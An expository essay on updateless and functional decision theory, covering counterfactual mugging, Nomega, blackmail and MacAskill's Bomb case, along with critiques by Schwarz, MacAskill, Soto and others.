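LessWrong's reference page on UDT gives an example in which UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can choose differently. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT 1.0 agent that sees heads has to guess what it would have chosen after tails. If it treats that choice as independent of its current one and thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it would have been $10, it takes $10. A UDT 1.1 agent compares complete policies. Always taking $20 yields $20, always taking $10 yields $10, and choosing differently after heads and tails yields nothing, so it takes $20.

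Dai had assumed that this kind of coordination would happen automatically, because a UDT 1.0 agent takes into account that its choices in different situations come from the same program. He changed his mind because of a case he restates in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each must choose option A or option B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. Knowing that the other copy reasons in the same way gives neither of them a reason to pick A over B. Adopting the policy "A if my number is 1, B if it is 2" guarantees that each gets the $10.

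UDT 1.0 can also fail on Drescher's boxes. Suppose the agent expects to take both boxes whatever it sees, and treats its choice on seeing a full box as independent of its choice on seeing an empty one. Changing only its choice for the full box would lower its average payoff from $11,000 to $10,990, and changing only its choice for the empty box would lower it to $10,010. It has to change both choices to average $990,000.

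Comparing whole policies is not enough to make an agent pay Omega, however. An agent that compared policies using the probabilities it has after seeing tails would value "pay after tails" at −$100. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) therefore prefers the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) credits the philosopher David Gauthier with the idea of choosing by policy in 1994, before Dai proposed it, and cites a decision procedure similar to Dai's that Christopher Meacham published in 2010.

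*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, by Tyrrell McAllister, writes the value of a policy *f* in UDT 1.1 as the sum, over every possible history *E*, of M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*), where U is the agent's utility function and M is the probability that *E* would happen if the agent followed *f*. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works. That is a large gap, since M must assign a probability to Omega's program outputting "give" if the agent's does. TDT has much the same gap, because Yudkowsky could not say in general how to draw the diagram.

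### Commitments that nobody made

LessWrong's page on UDT says that a UDT agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of them all beforehand. It pays Omega because, given the chance, it would have signed a contract to pay.

The same reasoning applies to threats. In an example on LessWrong's page, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small anyway. Revenge would now only add to her losses, so a CDT agent in her place would let the matter drop, and a thief who knew this would ignore the warning. Suppose that a theft costs Alice $100 and revenge costs her another $500. If people always steal from her when they know she is forgiving, but only 1% of the time when they know she is vengeful, being forgiving costs her $100 on average and being vengeful costs her $6.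 A UDT agent would therefore take revenge, even after the threat had failed to deter a theft.

The short description doesn't say who would have wanted the commitment, or when. Omega has to examine the agent at some point to predict what it will do. LessWrong's page describes this as a scan and explains what each kind of agent would say if asked to commit to paying.

| When someone asks | CDT | EDT | UDT |
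|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| After the scan, before the agent learns the result of the toss | Refuses | Agrees | Agrees |
| After the agent learns that the coin landed tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

Before the scan, a CDT agent wants to commit to paying, because the commitment changes what Omega will find. After the scan, it no longer wants to, because a commitment can't affect Omega's prediction and would only expose it to an even chance of losing $100. An EDT agent would still commit after the scan, because its commitment is evidence that Omega found an agent that pays. Since the CDT agent's preference changes, resolving today to keep every commitment it would have wanted to make isn't enough. It must still decide whether to follow its wishes from before or after the scan. UDT avoids this choice by using a prior that comes before every observation,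 including any news that a scan has taken place. In Nesov's story, the agent may have learned about the game only after Omega scanned it.

A CDT or EDT agent can pay without being updateless if it thinks it might be a simulation. If Omega predicts people by simulating them, an agent that has just heard "tails" can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. If it is, paying may cause the original to receive $10,000. This argument works only if Omega predicts by simulation and the simulation cares about the original's money.

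### Nomega

A commenter under Nesov's post invented a rival to Omega called No-mega, which other users soon shortened to Nomega. Nomega is as honest as Omega and as good at predicting. It asks for nothing, and it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid.

Suppose an agent will meet either Omega or Nomega, with prior probability *p* of meeting Nomega. A policy of paying is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is the better policy only if *p* is below $4,950 ÷ $14,950, or about 0.33. (Another commenter got 9/29, about 0.31, by assuming that Omega asks for $1,000.) If the two are equally likely, payers average $2,475 and refusers average $5,000.

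A UDT agent can't dismiss Nomega on the grounds that it has met Omega, because by the same reasoning it could dismiss heads on the grounds that it has seen tails. The problem becomes easy if the agent is told to forget the toss but remember that it is dealing with Omega, and people usually present it this way. But UDT's rule doesn't single out the toss as the one fact to forget.

A reply in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* appeals to the prior instead. It says that real agents presumably start from a broad prior over possible worlds, and that they should pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. A commenter on Nesov's post adds that for every Nomega there could be a being with the opposite rule, so the two roughly cancel out. Both replies seem to me reasonable guesses about what a sensible prior looks like, but UDT does not supply them.

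 To say that UDT pays Omega is to assume a prior on which Omega is slightly more than twice as likely as Nomega.

LessWrong's entry on the mugging describes a card game by the researcher Scott Garrabrant that has the same structure but needs no such visitor. Player A draws a high or a low card and may show it. Player B, who predicts A's habits almost perfectly, then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and A loses *p*² dollars. With a low card, A would like to show it and lose nothing. But if A always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, and A loses a dollar. Showing low cards therefore costs 50 cents on average, while never showing any card costs 25. A UDT player keeps a low card hidden and loses 25 cents, because the same policy would have reduced its loss if the card had been high. Garrabrant apparently plays this way himself. In *UDT1.01: The Story So Far* (2024), a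 forum user called Diffractor recalls that in a party game about a hidden werewolf, Garrabrant refused to answer questions about which team he was on, whether or not he was the werewolf.

### How much knowledge to set aside

The logical version of the mugging replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega asks for $100 if the 10,000th digit is even, and if it is odd, rewards people who would have paid had it been even. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might assign each possibility a probability of one half. A better mathematician could know the digit before Omega arrives, and it is then unclear which state of ignorance the mathematician should decide from.

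Martín Soto generalizes the difficulty in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). An agent that might face the mugging has a reason not to learn the digit, or at least not to let it affect its choices, but it also has ordinary reasons to learn it, since knowledge helps with most other problems. Soto thinks this trade-off recurs for every piece of information, and he sees a range of possible theories that update on some things and not on others. He grants that an agent that simply wants to do best by a fixed prior should be updateless, but he worries that the prior may be bad. An agent that settles its policy early does so when it knows least, and two such agents may each commit to an aggressive policy before learning anything about the other and end up in a fight that neither wanted.

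A reader objected that this describes bad reasoning and that a good updateless policy would avoid it, because a policy can make the agent's actions depend on what it later learns. Soto answered that a complex world will contain things the prior leaves out, however carefully the agent sets up that prior.

Diffractor made a related complaint about UDT 1.1 in a post published a month after Soto's. The number of policies grows so fast that nobody could compare them all. An agent that receives one of two signals before each of ten choices, with two acts available each time, already has about 10⁶¹⁶ policies. The agent also needs to know how the world would respond to each policy. Diffractor argues that UDT 1.1 uses an enormous amount of information about the agent's surroundings, and that its defenders have put all of it into the prior without explaining how an agent could have acquired it.

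### Paying on both sides of the coin

The most persuasive case for paying comes from a variant in which the person can win the prize on either side of the coin. Chris Leong and another forum user, Cousin_it, independently proposed this counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands. Omega then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the person would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who would pay after either result gains $9,900 whichever one comes up. Someone who would refuse each time, reasoning that the other result didn't happen, always gets nothing.

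In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong makes a similar point with a button that harms the person who would have existed if the coin had landed the other way. People who don't care about that other world would press the button after either result and end up worse off in both cases.

This is a problem for anyone who says that possibilities ruled out by observation can never matter to a choice. Someone who has just seen heads has reason to care what they would have done after tails, because Omega's payment depends on it. But an agent can pay here without being updateless. An EDT agent that expects to act alike after heads and after tails will take its own payment as evidence that Omega is about to give it $10,000 in the actual world, so it will pay for much the same reason that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

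In Nesov's original problem, the agent that pays doesn't get the reward. The LessWrong entry calls the mugging a "mixed-upside" case, meaning that the benefit of being updateless goes to a version of the agent that may not exist. In Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent that pays the cost also gets the reward. An agent that pays when mugged could even out the two outcomes by betting $5,050 on tails at even odds, which would leave it $4,950 ahead whichever way the coin landed. But it would have to place the bet before the toss, and an agent that knew about the game by then could have precommitted instead.

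## Functional Decision Theory and the dispute over whether paying is rational

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares presented Functional Decision Theory (FDT) as a rival to CDT and EDT that academic philosophers could assess. It combines TDT's idea of choosing the output of a computation with UDT's practice of judging by the prior. In a comment on *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Dai wrote that he was fine with people counting FDT as a version of UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents don't need binding precommitments. Critics reply that such agents will sometimes knowingly do themselves terrible harm.

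### The formula

Like TDT, FDT keeps the rule of maximizing expected value and changes only how the agent imagines each act *a*.

| Theory | What the agent maximizes |
|---|---|
| EDT | E(*V*), given Obs = *x* and Act = *a* |
| CDT | E(*V*), given Obs = *x* and do(Act = *a*) |
| FDT | E(*V*), given do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*) |

*V* is the value of the outcome, E(*V*) is its average, and *x* is what the agent has observed. *P* stands for the agent's probabilities, and *G* is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates whatever depends on it, and leaves everything else alone. An FDT agent performs the act *a* that would give the highest average value if the function FDT, applied to the agent's own beliefs and observations, output *a*. The definition of FDT refers to FDT itself, but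 this is harmless because the agent only needs a variable that stands for the function's output and doesn't need to know the output in advance.

FDT takes the idea of intervening on a function from TDT. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's action and the predictor's model of the agent both depend on the function's output, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. The last row of the table reflects UDT's influence, since the agent no longer takes *x* as given and uses it only to pick which variable to set. It sets FDT(*P*, *G*, full) if it sees a full box and FDT(*P*, *G*, empty) if it sees an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that sets a whole policy, as UDT 1.1 does, but they leave it out of the paper because they think it matters only in problems with several agents.

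FDT differs from Dai's theory in how the agent supposes that its program gives a certain output. Dai's agent asks how probable each history is given that output, which resembles conditioning on news, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output. The two methods could give different results in the gum problem if carriers of the gene tended to reason differently from other people. Conditioning on the output "don't chew" would then make the gene less likely, but intervening would not change its probability. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that conditions on the output, but they set it aside because nobody has defined probabilities conditional on a false mathematical statement.

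### What if the function had a different output?

Intervening has a similar difficulty. The agent needs the graph *G* to show what else would change if the function's output changed. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how an agent could work this out, and they call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Pearl showed how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for dependence on mathematical facts.

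FDT agents, like TDT agents, must imagine a mathematical impossibility. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then "if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty" is true, but so is "if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would contain a million". He also asks whether an agent that imagines a different output for one problem can assume that the outputs for other problems stay the same. If it can't, it may choose an act because of the advantages of some other act in some other problem.

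Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that ordinary people can think about how others predict them. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician doesn't yet know whether the conjecture is false, whereas the FDT agent in their paper is almost certain that she will take one box and must still imagine taking two.

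William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) argues that FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. She never models anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent should apparently treat the correlation like the one between chewing gum and abscesses, and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends UDT, suggested to him that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill replies that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

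MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines compute the same function. A foreign calculator might print a minus sign exactly when a familiar one doesn't. It may be computing the negative of each answer, or the same answer in a country where the minus sign means "positive". He says that without an account that settles such cases, FDT is "a promissory note".

### Blackmail

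Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had, because the predictable act earns the reward. They extend this argument to an agent's dealings with its future self. Someone who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a day at the gym at $1,000 may reason that one visit won't make the difference, and never go. An FDT agent notices that next week's decision will be just like this week's, so it goes to the gym. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time, so they don't think CDT needs repair.

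Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmail case in which both older theories, CDT and EDT, do badly. A blackmailer has a program that will publish something damaging to herself and her victim, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once it is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim will stop it. She doesn't want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay, because by then they can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. Either would have paid beforehand to bind itself to refuse.

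An FDT agent refuses to pay. If the blackmailer mistakenly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, being someone who refuses costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, while being someone who pays costs $1,000 every time. (With an error rate above 0.1%, the FDT agent would pay.) At the 0.09% rate, it refuses even when the program is already running and it knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it and that refusing will cost $1,000,000.

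In another of their cases, CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay and only an EDT agent pays. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house is clean and she will pay, or it is infested and she won't. The EDT agent pays because paying would be proof of a clean house. But the homeowner's policy affects only when letters arrive, not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is *p*, payers lose (1 − *p*) × $1,000 more on average than refusers.

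### A good disposition and a bad act

Parfit held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, makes the same point with a case of blackmail. A blackmailer threatens to reveal something that would ruin the victim unless he pays $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

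Schwarz is also unconvinced that FDT agents do better. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats, and he agrees that an engineer designing an agent should take this into account. But which kind of agent does better then depends on the world it will live in. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reader replied that someone could invent such a world to punish any theory.

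For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, which are like decision-determined ones except that only behaviour in the problem at hand may affect the outcome. They admit that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, a game could punish anyone who acts as an FDT agent would. The punishment would depend only on behaviour, yet an FDT agent would always lose.

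Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022) describes a reversed case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the reversed game, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call one game fairer than the other. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness does distinguish them, because a person can get the million in Newcomb's problem by choosing differently in that problem. But this doesn't show which disposition earns more overall. One of Schwarz's readers argued that situations that reward trustworthiness are common and vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity and reputation, so their choices may not have the structure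 of Newcomb's problem.

Caring about such things could protect an agent from blackmail without FDT. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave it alone. Schwarz would build an agent for our world by giving it desires like these. That agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

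Another of his cases, Procreation, concerns a man who knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He values existing, even miserably. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so as an FDT agent he has children. A CDT agent with the same father would have no children and a happier life. A defender of FDT can reply that the CDT agent owes his existence to his father's following FDT, and that a line of CDT agents would have died out. Whether FDT does better here depends on whether the comparison holds the father fixed.

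### Bomb

In MacAskill's Bomb case, the choice can bring no later benefit. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn them to death if they take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated this person and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that they would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right.

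If a life is worth $1,000,000, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the hitchhiker, the two choices compare as follows.

| | Average loss, judged by the prior | Loss with the bomb in Left |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 10⁻²⁴ × $1,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁸ | $1,000,000 |
| Take Right | About $100 | $100 |

An FDT agent uses the middle column and takes Left, which has the lower average loss unless a life is worth more than $10²⁶. MacAskill uses the last column. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs says that a person who knows for certain what each act will bring should take the act with the highest utility. Taking Left in Bomb violates this principle about as badly as a choice can.

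MacAskill suspects that FDT's defenders have confused the standard for judging acts with the procedure an agent should follow. The rules of chess determine what counts as winning, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb about queens and rooks. CDT is likewise a standard for judging acts, while the best procedure depends on the agent's surroundings. A causal theorist can use CDT to judge both acts and procedures, and conclude that people should become the kind who refuse blackmailers even though each refusal is irrational. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, similarly sees no independent reason to judge "winning" from any point of view except that of the agent who is choosing. In Newcomb's problem, the earlier self gains if the predictor expects one-boxing, but the later self gains nothing by doing it.

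Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's essay that Left is the best choice by the probabilities that define the problem. The predictor's error rate only makes sense if things could have gone differently, and he thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it. Across all the agents who enter the predictor's experiment, taking Left is like a betting strategy that almost always wins. But the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live, while a gambler can't withdraw a lost bet, and that difference matters to MacAskill.

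*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, argues that the person doesn't know they will burn. The predictor ran a simulation, and the simulated person saw the same things, so nobody who sees the bomb can tell whether they are the simulated person. If they are, taking Left harms nobody and saves the real person $100. A commenter replied that the predictor could have analysed the person's brain without simulating it. In that case, an FDT agent would still take Left but would have no reason to suspect it was a simulation.

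Other commenters objected that the note changes the problem. A person could decide to do the opposite of whatever the note predicts, and then no predictor could be both reliable and sure to leave a truthful note. If notes are very rare, the best policy may be to take Left when there is no note and Right when a note reports a bomb. FDT would then avoid MacAskill's conclusion, but only because he didn't specify what the simulation saw. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) does specify this. In his version, Omega predicts what the person will do on seeing a bomb in Left, and its error rate applies to exactly that situation, so an FDT agent takes Left and burns.

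### Binding in academic philosophy

Academic philosophers were discussing the same issue before FDT. Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) examines a defence of standard decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, each half the size of the last. Each piece she takes gives her utility equal to its size, up to a total of 1, but she loses 10 if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking the next one leaves her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends at −9. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number. The three philosophers conclude that Eve does badly because she cannot bind herself, not because her decision theory is wrong.

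The general form of this defence, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that bad results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. He argues that we should reject it. Even if we accept it, it doesn't answer the charge that CDT leaves its followers poor, because a predictor might make her prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent that could bind itself perfectly would then still take both boxes. Meacham also considers "cohesive expected utility theory", on which an agent does what it would have bound itself to do. Schmied thinks this is the academic theory closest to FDT.

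Schwarz is more sympathetic to binding and accepts that a rational agent may end up taking one box, but he doesn't think the agent can rationally decide to. On his view, someone who has bound themselves to one-boxing carries out the plan like an automaton and decides nothing when the boxes appear.

### Similar behaviour without a new theory

An agent that can rewrite its own code might get FDT's benefits while starting from CDT. A LessWrong contributor argued in 2010 that self-modification is the correct justification for UDT, because an agent that expects counterfactual mugging tomorrow would rewrite itself today to pay. This argument supports paying in fewer cases than UDT does. Suppose Omega says that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had a reason to modify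 themselves to pay. By the 2010 argument nobody should pay, but a UDT agent whose prior gave both skies an even chance would. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies the related problem of which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself, and sketches results for several versions of UDT.

Schmied suggests making a single standing commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls the study of what this covers "commitment theory", and says it gives the same practical advice as FDT without claiming that burning to death is rational. He argues that people already bind themselves in small ways, as when they resolve at night to get up early. A commitment made today comes too late for a CDT agent that a predictor has already examined, but Schmied thinks hardly anyone has been predicted that closely. He accepts that whether a person could keep the commitment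 in front of a bomb is an empirical question.

Seeing the bomb would be a reason to doubt one's own commitment. Suppose someone is 99% sure that their commitment would hold. People whose commitment holds see a bomb once in a trillion trillion cases, and people whose commitment fails almost always see one. On seeing the bomb, this person should put the chance that their commitment will hold at about 0.99 × 10⁻²⁴ ÷ 0.01, or roughly 10⁻²². One of Schmied's readers wrote an ending along these lines, in which the hero concludes that Omega knew his commitment was weak, and takes Right.

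The remaining approach keeps CDT but has the agent allow for the possibility that it is Omega's simulation. But a commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that humans plausibly care about themselves in particular, and such a person has no reason to burn for the sake of a copy. In *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, Nate Soares (2022) answers this kind of objection by arguing that when several copies run the same algorithm, there is no further fact about which one is really "you".

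Even a CDT agent that cares only about the real person's fate might not take Left in Bomb, because the simulation argument supports whichever choice the agent already expects to make. If it expects to take Right, the simulation and the real person will both see a bomb, so it gives itself a 50% chance of being real. Taking Left would then carry equal chances of death and of saving $100, so it takes Right. If it were already confident of taking Left, seeing a bomb would make it almost certain that it was the simulation, and it would take Left.

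The approach can also lose money. A LessWrong commenter changed counterfactual mugging so that Omega asks for $101 after one result of the coin toss and awards a $100 prize after the other. To decide whether to award the prize, Omega runs two simulations of the agent. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be any of the three copies gives itself a two-thirds chance of being a simulation. It values paying at ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33, so it pays. But an agent that always pays wins $100 half the time and loses $101 half the time, for an average loss of 50 cents per game.

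The simulation argument's defender replied that the agent had counted the prize twice, since the real agent receives $100 only once, and only if both simulations pay. If each simulation gets credit for $50, paying is worth ⅔ × $50 − ⅓ × $101, or about −33 cents, and the agent refuses. But to divide the credit, the agent must calculate what its policy earns over the whole game, which is what a UDT agent does from the start.
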